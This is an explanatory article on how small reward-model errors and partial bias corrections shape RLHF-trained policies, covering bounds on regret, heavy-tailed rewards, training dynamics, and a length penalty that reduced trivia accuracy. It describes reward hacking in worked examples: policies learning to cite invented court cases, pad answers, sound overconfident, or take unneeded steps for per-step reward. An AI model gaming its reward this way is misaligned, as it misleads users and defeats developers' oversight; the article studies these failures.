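The more accurate of two reward models can produce a much worse policy, even if it is almost always right. Developers usually choose between versions of a reward model by testing both on a fixed set of answers and keeping the one with the smaller error, on the assumption that it will also produce the better policy.

### One wrong score in 10,000

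Suppose an assistant answers legal questions. Under the reference policy, about half of its answers are good (R = 1) and about half are poor (R = −1), and the reward model scores all of these exactly right. But one answer in 10,000 cites invented court cases. Such an answer has a true reward of −5, and the reward model, which can't look up the cases, gives it +5.

By the usual tests this reward model is excellent. Its average absolute error is 0.001 points, its scores have a correlation of 0.995 with the true reward, and it misranks only about one random pair of answers in 5,000. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives these results:

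| λ | Answers with invented cases | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 37% | 2.45 | −1.24 |
| 3 | 97% | 4.88 | −4.82 |

At λ = 2, the policy is only 3.1 nats from the reference policy, but more than a third of its answers cite cases that don't exist.

Making the bad answers rarer helps little. If they were one in a million answers, the average error would be 100 times smaller, but the λ at which they make up over half of the policy's output would rise only from 2.1 to 3.3. Training multiplies probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with λ, so this threshold rises only with the logarithm of the bad answers' rarity.

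*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, proves that for a given data distribution that covers every possible answer, a low enough average error guarantees low regret, meaning that the policy loses little true reward compared with the best one available. But however low the error limit is set, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can meet it and still lead to a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

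A reward model's average error can rule out individual errors above one point only if it is smaller than the probability of the rarest answer. For text hundreds of words long, that probability is so small that no test could confirm an average error below it.

Two corrections that reduce the average error equally can also have different effects. Suppose one correction removes the whole error from half of the answers with invented cases, perhaps those that name a well-known court, while a second removes half of the error from all of them. Both halve the average error. After the first correction, the policy at λ = 3 still cites invented cases in 94% of its answers. After the second, an answer with invented cases scores 0, less than a good answer, so such answers stay rare at every λ. In this example, a correction that shrinks every error by the same share keeps invented cases rare at every λ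 once c is above 0.4. Below that, it only raises the λ at which they become common.

### When does a small error guarantee a small loss?

A small error does guarantee a small loss if it is small on every possible answer. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of reward training from existing policies, notes that if two rewards never differ by more than ε, any policy's value under one is within ε of its value under the other. A policy that is optimal for the measured reward therefore falls short of the true optimum by at most 2ε, since its measured value can be too high by ε and the best policy's too low by ε.

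With a KL penalty, results in the same paper imply that the loss in the penalized objective is at most ½λε², which is a much tighter limit when λε is small. At λ = 1, errors of at most 0.1 points can lower that objective by no more than 0.005 points. Few developers could guarantee such a small error everywhere, though. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports that in many realistic cases the measured and true rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

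Other guarantees cap how much more likely an answer can become. If no answer could become more than ten times as likely as before training, invented cases could never exceed 0.1% of the assistant's output, and the average absolute error could never exceed ten times its original size. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that such a cap still leads to a positive true reward in some cases where a KL penalty fails.

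*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a more flexible limit, which multiplies the error on the reward model's training data by an amplification factor that depends on how far the policy has moved from those data. One such factor is the root-mean-square ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. For the legal assistant at λ = 2, this factor is about 37. The root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.1, so the average error after training can be at most 3.7, which is also its actual value. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can stay small while the factor becomes large.

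Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. They examined such proxies in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood sugar regulation, and in reward-based training of language models. In the traffic simulation, the proxy for short commutes was average speed. In each setting, the correlation broke down once a policy optimized the proxy, and that policy earned less true reward than the reference policy.

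They proved that a penalty on the χ² ("chi-squared") divergence, which averages (probability ratio − 1)² over the reference policy's answers, can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. The reasoning is short. Write ρ for the correlation between the two rewards and measure both in standard deviations. The measured reward then consists of ρ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it, and no policy can raise the average of that remainder by more than √(1 − ρ²) · √χ². Therefore

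true gain ≥ [measured gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²] / ρ.

For the legal assistant at λ = 1, this bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.68 points, close to the actual 0.71. At λ = 2 the right-hand side is negative, so the bound guarantees no improvement, and the policy does not improve. With a better correlation, the policy can move further before the bound stops guaranteeing an improvement.

The choice of answers to label also matters. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret using the remaining error on the labeled answers and a coverage factor. This factor is small if the labeled answers represent every policy on a path from the policy the measured reward produces to the one the true reward would produce. Bounded rewards limit the error term, but the coverage factor can still be arbitrarily large, so the method focuses on reducing the coverage factor.

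### Does accuracy predict how good the policy will be?

These results allow a wide gap between error and regret, but they don't show how wide it usually is. To measure it, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, randomly reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes.

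For every pairing, the researchers calculated how accurately the substitute ranked answers, as judged by the "true" model. They then optimized a policy against the substitute and compared its gain in "true" reward with the gain from optimizing the "true" model directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this relative gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues describe the relationship as weak, and policies trained with about equally accurate reward models could have quite different regrets.

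Testing on more relevant answers didn't reliably make accuracy a better predictor of regret. Accuracy on answers sampled from the model that the researchers later optimized predicted regret no better overall than accuracy on the original test set, which contained answers from many models. Matching the topic helped for best-of-n, but for reinforcement learning the rank correlation between accuracy and regret, both measured on mathematics prompts, was only about 0.15. Using more answers per prompt did improve the predictions.

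Accuracy is probably a better measure when errors come from random label reversals than it is in general. The ten reward models shared a starting point and a dataset and differed mainly in how much noise their labels contained, and noise does fairly predictable harm. Reward models from different developers also differ in their biases. When Shang and colleagues compared 13 such models, the rank correlation between accuracy and results after training was below 0.4 for every language model they tested. The two studies measured success differently, so the gap between 0.61 and 0.4 is only a rough indication.

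### Errors with heavy tails

In the legal example, no score was higher than 5. If a few answers can have enormous scores, a policy can reach any average measured reward while staying very close to the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards, whose probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

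The proof constructs the policy. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the probability of answers that score above t to c/t (c here is any number, not the corrected share). This adds about c points or more to the average score. The cost is approximately

K ≈ (c/t) · log(1 / original probability of exceeding t).

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so K shrinks toward zero as t rises. Suppose the original probability of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy can gain at least ten points by scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases, where K is 0.15 nats, or by scoring above a million in one case in 100,000, where K is 0.0003 nats. If the original probability were e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed, K would be about ten nats for each of these policies.

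If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with near-zero KL divergence from the reference policy must have almost the same average true reward. The measured reward can then rise without limit with almost no gain in true reward. The exact formula for the best policy also fails, because the average of exp(λr̂) is infinite and no finite Z can make the probabilities add up to one.

As calculated earlier, errors that are independent of the true reward don't affect its average at a given λ, provided the average of exp(λe) is finite. Kwa and colleagues proved that if these errors are also light-tailed and the true reward has no upper bound, the average true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

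Independence is a demanding condition, and an error that merely averages zero is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The reward model scores exceptional answers, those more than one standard deviation from the mean, exactly right. The scores of ordinary answers contain random errors with a standard deviation of two, which average zero at every level of quality. At λ = 5, a perfect reward model would produce a gain of five points. This one produces less than one point, because the highest scores almost all belong to ordinary answers with lucky errors. Even with unlimited optimization, the policy settles near a true reward of one, the best that an "ordinary" answer can achieve. (The paper puts the limit at zero for a policy that accepts only scores above a rising threshold, but the same calculation gives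 one there too.)

### How heavy are the tails in real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts roughly followed a bell curve. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavy tail. One outlier could point to a heavy tail, but a standard statistical estimate was consistent with a light one.

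Sampling rarely produces extreme answers, so the researchers also ran a search algorithm that changes tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points but add more than 13 nats of KL divergence, so the search didn't find a way to reach high scores with little divergence.

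This evidence is limited because both reward models are small and old by current standards, a sample of 16,000 reveals little about scores that occur once in a million answers, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the score, which usually but not always indicates the tail of the error.

Developers can rule out heavy tails by giving the reward upper and lower limits, as a rubric with a fixed number of points does. The legal assistant shows that this isn't enough, since its scores always stayed between −1 and 5. Kwa and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the OpenAI experiments, in which the true reward fell even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. They attribute the fall to dependence between the error and the true reward.

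### Where a training run sends probability

The calculations so far describe the best policy for a given reward, but a training run might never reach it. Shang and colleagues analyzed a simplified version of policy gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. It has one prompt, exact gradients and a separate adjustable number for each answer, its logit, which determines the answer's probability. In the absence of a KL penalty, the logit of answer y grows at the rate

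π(y) · (r̂(y) − average r̂).

In the formula for the best policy, by contrast, how much raising λ changes the odds between two answers depends only on the difference in their scores. With the additional factor π(y), a common answer can gain probability relative to a better but rarer one.

Two kinds of error are usually harmless for this reason. If an answer's wrong score is below the policy's average at the start of training, the policy doesn't learn to give that answer more often, so it matters little whether the score should have been slightly higher or lower. The exception is an answer that deserved the top score. Errors on very improbable answers also have little effect, since the policy hardly ever gives those answers. For a while, this keeps errors on invented cases from affecting the legal assistant much. But in the theorem behind this result, the probability below which errors can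 be ignored shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

The factor also explains how an answer with middling reward can stall training. In their simulations, Shang and colleagues gave the best answer a reward of 1, a middling answer 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time, the middling one 10% of the time and bad ones otherwise, the average reward is −0.80. The logit of the best answer then grows at 0.01 × 1.80 = 0.018, and that of the middling answer at 0.10 × 1.60 = 0.16, about nine times as fast. As the middling answer takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8, and the best answer's logit grows slowly because its advantage and probability are both small. Shang and colleagues proved that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

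*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a related result in which the inferior answer starts out only twice as likely as the best one. Even with exact gradients, the inferior answer's lead grows exponentially large before training can reverse it. The average reward rises throughout this phase, so a developer watching the reward would see steady progress.

An error can therefore be beneficial. If the reward model wrongly gives the middling answer a reward of −1, the policy goes straight to the best answer. In the simulations, training on this reward model led to a high true reward much sooner than training on the true reward did.

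The same mechanism makes some moderate errors harmful. A bad answer that scores higher than the best one can lead to reward hacking, but a bad answer with a mid-range score can also delay training if it is common. A partial correction may therefore replace reward hacking with a delay in training. Suppose it lowers the score of a common bad answer from the top of the range to the middle. The best policy no longer gives that answer when λ is large, but the policy being trained may still give it for a long time.

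Shang and colleagues found an example of this with partial credit. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on prompts with two additional requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When the model was much better at one requirement at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the two requirements were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well. There were exceptions, including cases where the model learned both requirements only with partial credit.

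### Ignoring the mistakes that do no harm

If some errors are harmless, an accuracy test should not count them. Shang and colleagues designed a harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. Calculating it requires sample answers from the policy, so the same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy trained against it.

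To evaluate harm-aware accuracy, the researchers trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, repeating every run three times. Another reward model, the gold model, served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy typically predicted the true gain better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by harm-aware accuracy led to lower regret. The pattern held with a different dataset, a different gold model and a GPT model as the judge.

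The improvement was modest, with correlations still below 0.4 and some negative. A further version, which gave less weight to improbable answers, wasn't consistently better. Errors on improbable answers are therefore probably not the main reason ordinary accuracy predicts poorly, at least for these models. The theory covers a single prompt, but real training changes the answers to many prompts at once. An accuracy score also doesn't measure how strongly a reward model's mistakes reinforce one another.

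### False positives and false negatives

For tasks with right and wrong answers, an error is either a false positive, which rewards a wrong answer, or a false negative, which withholds the reward from a right one. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of these two errors on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning integer arithmetic. They knew every correct answer, so they could add or remove errors at will.

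One set of experiments added controlled amounts of error to correct rewards. With total error held constant, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Errors that depended on the policy's own predictions also did substantially more harm than errors that were independent of them. Independent errors reward different wrong answers at different times, so their effects partly cancel. Errors that follow the policy's confidence keep rewarding the same wrong answer, and each reward makes the policy more confident in it.

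Self-rewarding training produces errors of this dependent type. In the version that Tan and colleagues used next, the model answered each problem 32 times, and every answer that agreed with the most common one received a reward. Whenever the most common answer was wrong, training reinforced it. The researchers then used the correct answers to repair some of the rewards at each training step:

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
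|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives, no false positives | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the false positives helped about as much as correcting every false negative, and correcting half of them helped much more. The first corrections helped the most. Correcting a tenth of the false positives gave almost a quarter of the improvement from correcting all of them, and correcting half gave two thirds.

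Part of the difference between the two kinds of error is that when the vote goes wrong, there are more false positives to correct, because the winning wrong answer is by definition at least as common as the right one. Correcting only the false negatives also leaves the wrong answer with a full reward, and the more common answer then gains faster, by the mechanism Shang and colleagues describe. The controlled experiments found that false positives are worse even when the total error is equal, but they don't show how much of the gap in the table this explains.

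For the partial corrections, the researchers found and repaired errors in the policy's newest answers at every step, so the corrected share stayed the same throughout training. Most real corrections lack this advantage. If a developer repairs a reward model only once, on old answers, the corrected share may change during training.

### When a constant error matters

An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt has no effect in single-turn training, as earlier calculations showed. But in tasks with many steps, a constant error in the reward for each step can be harmful. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to move forward. After a million steps of training with the true reward, they subtracted one point from the reward at every step and continued training. The average true return (the total true reward over an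 episode) fell from 3,193 to between 1,862 and 2,250 after 250,000 to a million further steps, a drop of 30 to 42%.

A constant b added to the reward at every step changes the total for an episode of T steps by b · T. If all episodes are equally long, every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the same. But a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, or after 1,000 steps if it doesn't, so T depends on how the robot moves. The standard Hopper reward includes one point per step for staying upright, and the shift cancels this incentive.

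Suppose a careful gait earns three points per step for all 1,000 steps, and a faster one earns four points per step but makes the robot fall after 700. The careful gait has the higher true return, 3,000 against 2,800. If the reward model scores every step one point too low, the totals become 2,000 and 2,100, so training favors the gait that ends in a fall.

Episode length probably doesn't fully explain the result. Since an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, the original policies would have earned at least 2,193 points under the shifted reward, more than the final policies could plausibly have earned. Training therefore reduced even the total shifted reward the robots received. The algorithm also discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so it gives little weight to a fall several hundred steps away. The sudden change in rewards may also have disrupted its estimates. Zhang and colleagues compared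 the robots with their own earlier performance, not with robots that kept training on the true reward, so ordinary instability may account for some of the decline.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model that works on a task in many steps and receives a score for each. If the reward model overrates every step by 0.1 points, 50 unnecessary steps earn five undeserved points. After 80% of the error is removed, earning the same bonus takes 250 unnecessary steps, but the policy still gains by delaying if extra steps carry no penalty. Scores learned from comparisons are particularly prone to this problem because their zero point is arbitrary. When the policy can decide how many steps to take, the choice of zero point affects whether it finishes early or keeps going.

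## What happens when one bias is removed and others remain?

The examples of the legal assistant and the assistant that pads its answers each involved one kind of scoring error, but a real reward model usually has several biases, and a correction may remove only some of them. Econometricians face the same problem in regressions that omit several relevant variables, where removing one source of bias can increase the total bias.

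### Controlling for one omitted variable of two

Suppose a researcher has accurate data on pay and schooling but ignores two other influences. People from rich families stay in school longer and also earn more for other reasons, so leaving out family wealth overstates how much schooling raises pay. People who care more about interesting work than money may stay in school longer too, but they earn less, so leaving out this preference understates the effect of schooling. The researcher can find data on family wealth but not on the preference.

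Measure every variable in standard deviations. Let a₁ be the effect of family wealth on schooling and b₁ its direct effect on pay, and let a₂ and b₂ be the same effects for the preference. If wealth and the preference are unrelated, the bias in the estimated effect of schooling is

with no controls: a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

controlling for wealth: a₂b₂ / (1 − a₁²).

Steiner and Kim (2016) derive both expressions in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*. With a₁ = 0.5, b₁ = 0.4, a₂ = 0.4 and b₂ = −0.4, the two biases are 0.20 and −0.16, so the estimate without controls is 0.04 too high. Controlling for wealth removes the 0.20 but leaves the −0.16, which becomes −0.21 when divided by the denominator. The bias is now about five times as large and has the opposite sign.

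Most of the increase comes from removing a bias that offset another. When the two biases have opposite signs, controlling for wealth always makes the estimate worse if the bias from the preference is more than half the size of the bias from wealth. The denominator increases the remaining bias further, an effect called bias amplification. Schooling varies less among people from equally rich families, so the preference accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation. Amplification can make the estimate worse even when both biases have the same sign. If a₁ is 0.9, amplification multiplies the remaining bias by 5.3, and controlling for wealth increases the total bias once the bias from the preference is about a quarter of the size of the bias from wealth.

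A less reliable measure of wealth can give a more accurate estimate. If the wealth data have a reliability of 0.2, controlling for them removes only 20% of the wealth bias. In the example, this leaves a total bias of 0.16 − 0.16 = 0, so the estimate is exactly right. But the researcher could not plan this without knowing the size of the bias from the unobserved preference.

Steiner and Kim write that textbooks regularly advise researchers to add control variables in the belief that this will at least do no harm. The political scientist Kevin Clarke criticized that advice in *The Phantom Menace* (2005). In *Omitted Variables, Countervailing Effects, and the Possibility of Overadjustment*, Clarke, Kenkel and Rueda (2018) worked out when controlling for one of two offsetting variables increases the bias. They found that these conditions are not rare in actual data, and that two common safeguards,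 balance tests and sensitivity analysis, do not protect against the problem. De Luca, Magnus and Peracchi (2018) likewise show in *Balanced Variable Addition in Linear Models* that a longer regression can be further from the truth than a shorter one when both leave something out.

Clarke asserted that an extra control can never reduce the variance of an estimate. Vance and Ritter (2012) showed in *The Phantom Menace of Omitted Variables. A Comment* that it can, so a relevant control may be worth adding for that reason alone. A researcher can also be more confident that adding controls will reduce the bias if all the omitted variables are known to push the estimate in the same direction and the available controls include the most important of them, provided no control determines schooling almost by itself.

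### The theory of the second best

Economists had already reached a more general result in 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published *The General Theory of Second Best*. They showed that when an economy departs from ideal conditions in several ways, and some of these can't be fixed, following the ideal rules one at a time wherever possible doesn't generally lead to the best achievable outcome. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) quotes Lancaster's recollection of how the idea arose in a conversation about customs unions and indirect taxes.

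Suppose a country charges a 50% tariff on all imported shoes. A pair costs $10 from a distant producer and $12 from a neighboring country. With the tariff, shoppers would pay $15 or $18, so they buy from the distant producer. The country then forms a customs union with its neighbor and drops the tariff on the neighbor's goods only. Shoppers switch to the neighbor's shoes at $12. They save $3 a pair, but the treasury loses $5 in tariff revenue, so removing one of two equal tariffs costs the country as a whole $2 a pair. Cheaper shoes may also lead people to buy more of them, which offsets some of the loss.

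Sometimes the best response to one distortion is to add another. Lancaster's original example had a regulated monopoly and a second monopoly whose high price nobody could change. Under ideal conditions, the regulator would set the price equal to the cost of producing one more unit. Because the other monopoly overcharged, the best regulated price was generally above that cost.

Economists disagree about what this means in practice. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when neither the ideal nor the second-best outcome is achievable, the best policy under quite general conditions is to follow the ideal rules piecemeal. Lipsey (2012) disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, arguing that the effect of any policy change depends on its context. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses the whole theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes". For a reward model, the relevant context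 includes how the biased features vary together, and we can calculate the effect of that.

### Padding and confidence

Give the assistant that pads its answers a second flaw. Let f measure how confident an answer sounds beyond what its content justifies, and let

R = q,  r̂ = q + p + f.

Under the reference policy, all three properties follow the same bell curve as before. Quality is independent of the other two, but padding and confidence have a correlation of −0.8, because disclaimers and qualifications add padding and make an answer sound less sure. The correlation would probably be weaker in real answers.

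By the covariance identity, the average of each feature changes with λ at a rate equal to its covariance with the score, which stays constant in this example. For padding, the rate is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and it is the same for confidence. Each bonus pulls one feature up and the other down, so the two biases mostly cancel. Once a correction removes the padding bonus, the score is q + f, and nothing offsets the pull toward confidence:

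| Share of the padding bias removed (c) | Change in average padding | Change in average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2λ | +0.2λ |
| 0.5 | −0.3λ | +0.6λ |
| 0.8 | −0.6λ | +0.84λ |
| 1 | −0.8λ | +1.0λ |

At λ = 5, training against the uncorrected reward model makes the average answer one standard deviation more confident, while training against the model with its padding bonus removed makes it five standard deviations more confident. If the harm to readers grows with the square of the unjustified confidence, the correction makes that harm 25 times as large. An audit of padding alone would still show a complete success, because the score no longer rewards padding and the policy's answers contain less of it. Removing the confidence bonus as well would leave both padding and confidence at their levels before training.

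With a correlation of +0.8, the same correction would reduce the change in both features. Before it, both would rise by 1.8λ. Removing the padding bonus would lower this to 0.8λ for padding and 1.0λ for confidence. A developer who doesn't know the sign of the correlation, and thinks both signs equally likely, should expect the correction to halve the sum of the two squared changes. This supports something like Ng's position for developers who don't know how the features are related. But they can measure the correlation on the reference policy's answers, and if it is clearly negative, removing only one bias could make the changes larger.

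### How a fixed distance strengthens the remaining biases

The calculation so far kept λ the same before and after the correction. Many developers instead train until the policy reaches a certain KL divergence. In that case, a correction can strengthen the remaining biases even if all the features are independent.

Suppose quality, padding and confidence are independent and normally distributed with unit variance, and each has a weight of one in the score r̂. The variance of r̂ is then 3, and K = ½λ² · Var(r̂). At K = 6 nats, λ is 2, and each feature rises by two standard deviations. Removing the padding bonus lowers the variance to 2, so the policy can reach λ = 2.45 at the same K. Quality and confidence then each rise by 2.45 standard deviations, about 22% more than before.

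In general, removing a feature that accounts for a share s of the score's variance multiplies the movement along the other features by 1/√(1 − s). This is the square root of the factor 1/(1 − a₁²) in Steiner and Kim's formula, where a₁² is the share of the variation in schooling that comes from wealth. Training algorithms that divide scores by their standard deviation have the same effect at a fixed λ, because when a correction lowers the standard deviation, dividing by it enlarges the rest of the score.

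The extra movement also improves quality, so the correction may still be worthwhile. Suppose padding and unjustified confidence each cause readers to lose 0.1 points times the square of their amount. At 6 nats, the gain in the average true reward, apart from a constant, is 2 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.2 points before the correction and 2.45 − 0.6 = 1.85 after it. But if padding is nearly harmless, with a loss of 0.01 times its square, and unjustified confidence has a loss of 0.3 times its square, the correction lowers the gain from 0.76 to 0.65, because it removes the less harmful bias and makes the more harmful one worse.

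### Classifying the results of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes of correcting a reward model. They compare a policy optimized against the original model with one optimized against the corrected model, using the same KL penalty coefficient for both. The classes depend on whether the true reward rose or fell and whether the correction changed the average of any other spurious feature. A feature is spurious if it gives no further information about the true reward once the prompt and the other features are known.

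| True reward | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In the example with a correlation of −0.8, the bias substitution is neutral if readers don't mind unjustified confidence and harmful if they mind it enough.

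Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed from audit data can reliably tell successful correction, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection apart. Their proof uses the same kind of reward model, with r̂ = q + p + f, R = q and a correction that removes the bonus for p. In the audit data, the three features are independent. The researchers then apply the correction with four different reference policies, which differ only in how padding correlates with the other two features:

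| Correlation of padding with confidence | Correlation of padding with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5λ | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5λ | +0.5λ | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5λ | −0.1λ | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5λ | Overcorrection |

The proof allows any small positive number in place of 0.1. Removing the padding bonus helps when padding and quality are negatively correlated, because the bonus had been pulling the policy away from good answers. If the correlation is positive, the bonus had been raising quality by accident, so removing it lowers quality. All four rows have the same reward model, correction and audit data, so their audit scores are identical, even if the auditors know the true reward of each audited answer. Adding more tests on the same data doesn't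 help.

In the table's row for harmful bias substitution, confidence falls: the policy raised it by 1.5λ before the correction and by only λ afterward. The row still qualifies because the definition counts any change in another spurious feature as redirection, even a decrease. A policy that exploits both features less can therefore count as a case of substitution, though in ordinary language this row is an overcorrection. The theorem doesn't depend on this quirk. If the correlation between padding and confidence is changed from 0.5 to −0.5, confidence rises by 0.5λ after the correction, and the true reward in the table stays the same. But readers who see a claim that a correction caused bias substitution should check whether the other feature rose or fell.

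The theorem also requires audit data that differ from the reference policy's answers. If the auditors use the reference policy's own answers and know λ, they can reweight each answer by exp(λ r̂) to estimate what training would do. Lamparth and colleagues agree but note that this estimate is unreliable when the trained policy favors answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The theorem shows only that audit scores can't settle the question in every case, and they can still be informative, as Wen and colleagues found when they compared accuracy with the results of training.

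The choice of audit data can even reverse a correction. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, the score includes a bonus of p + p², which falls and then rises as padding increases. A correction fitted to answers with typical padding subtracts one point per unit of padding. Among answers that average 1.5 standard deviations less padding, more padding lowers the score, so a correction fitted to them adds 1.4 points per unit. Padding happened to be correlated with quality in that simulation, so subtracting points for it lowered the true reward and adding points raised it.

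### Measuring the policy's own outputs

A companion theorem shows that a developer can tell the classes apart by measuring the policies' outputs. The developer trains one policy on each version of the reward model, collects answers from both, and compares the two sets of answers on average true reward and the average of each spurious feature. The proof takes only a few lines because these averages define the classes.

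Obtaining the measurements is the hard part. To measure the true reward, developers need human ratings or an independent judge, both of which have errors. Averages can also miss a change. If half of the answers become overconfident and the other half too hesitant, average confidence may stay the same. Some averages will also move by chance in finite samples, so Lamparth and colleagues ignore changes within a margin of error. They don't adjust for the number of features tested, which helps them catch substitution but allows more false alarms. With ten independent features and a 5% false-positive rate for each, a harmless correction has about a 40% chance of appearing to redirect the policy.

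A finding that a correction succeeded applies only to the features that someone measured. Lamparth and colleagues say that even after correcting many biases at once, researchers should claim only "no substitution within the measured panel". The definition of redirection covers only spurious features, so it excludes a shift onto a partly useful feature such as length. The classification can therefore miss a real shift onto length, and it can also raise a false alarm when a bias shrinks.

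Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two reference policies of different origins. If the true reward doesn't improve, they also recommend trying several values of c. An improvement at some intermediate c would mean the full correction was too strong. If no value helps, the correction has probably removed something useful.

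Lamparth and colleagues then checked 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to certify a success. In five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although two of those five results come from Lamparth and colleagues' own retest. Another twelve measured an improvement on the trained policy's outputs but did not report what happened to a stated set of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true reward on the trained policy's outputs. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence.

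These numbers reflect gaps in the evidence, and the 12 works with measured improvements may well include real successes. A developer who cares mainly about the true reward might accept a contaminated success. But without measuring the other features, the developer can't know what the next round of training will amplify.

### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

To look for substitution during training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, against Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran each version four times for 600 steps.

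They then tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
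| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The larger penalty shortened the answers as intended and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Stated confidence also became less informative. The chance that a correct answer came with a higher stated probability than a wrong one was 72% without a penalty and 65% with the larger penalty. None of this happened without a penalty, so the penalty must be responsible.

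Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful bias substitution. They argue that a length penalty discourages qualifications, which take up words, and that reward models tend to score a confident tone as a sign of quality. This explanation is the padding example with a negative correlation. It is plausible, but the experiment supports it only modestly. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43 because accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by only four. The definition counts any change in another spurious feature, so the result qualifies as "harmful bias substitution" rather than "overcorrection" only because of that four-point rise. The rise doesn't show that a pull toward confidence caused the loss of accuracy.

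Overcorrection is a serious alternative explanation. The researchers used penalties of a fixed size instead of fitting them to the reward model's dependence on length. Training without a penalty lengthened the average answer by 12 tokens. Answers ended up slightly shorter than before training with the smaller penalty, and 22 tokens shorter with the larger one. If length changed linearly with the penalty, about 3 points per 100 tokens would have kept it at its original level, and the larger penalty was more than twice that. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, which may have hidden some of the original length bias. With the smaller penalty, the accuracy estimate was 4 points lower than without a penalty, and the margins of error overlapped. Clear damage appeared only with the larger penalty, which made answers much shorter than before training.

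The accuracy test was also unlikely to show a benefit. Training without a penalty left TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the length bias had caused no measurable loss there for a correction to reverse. Readers may have preferred the shorter answers, but a trivia score doesn't measure that.

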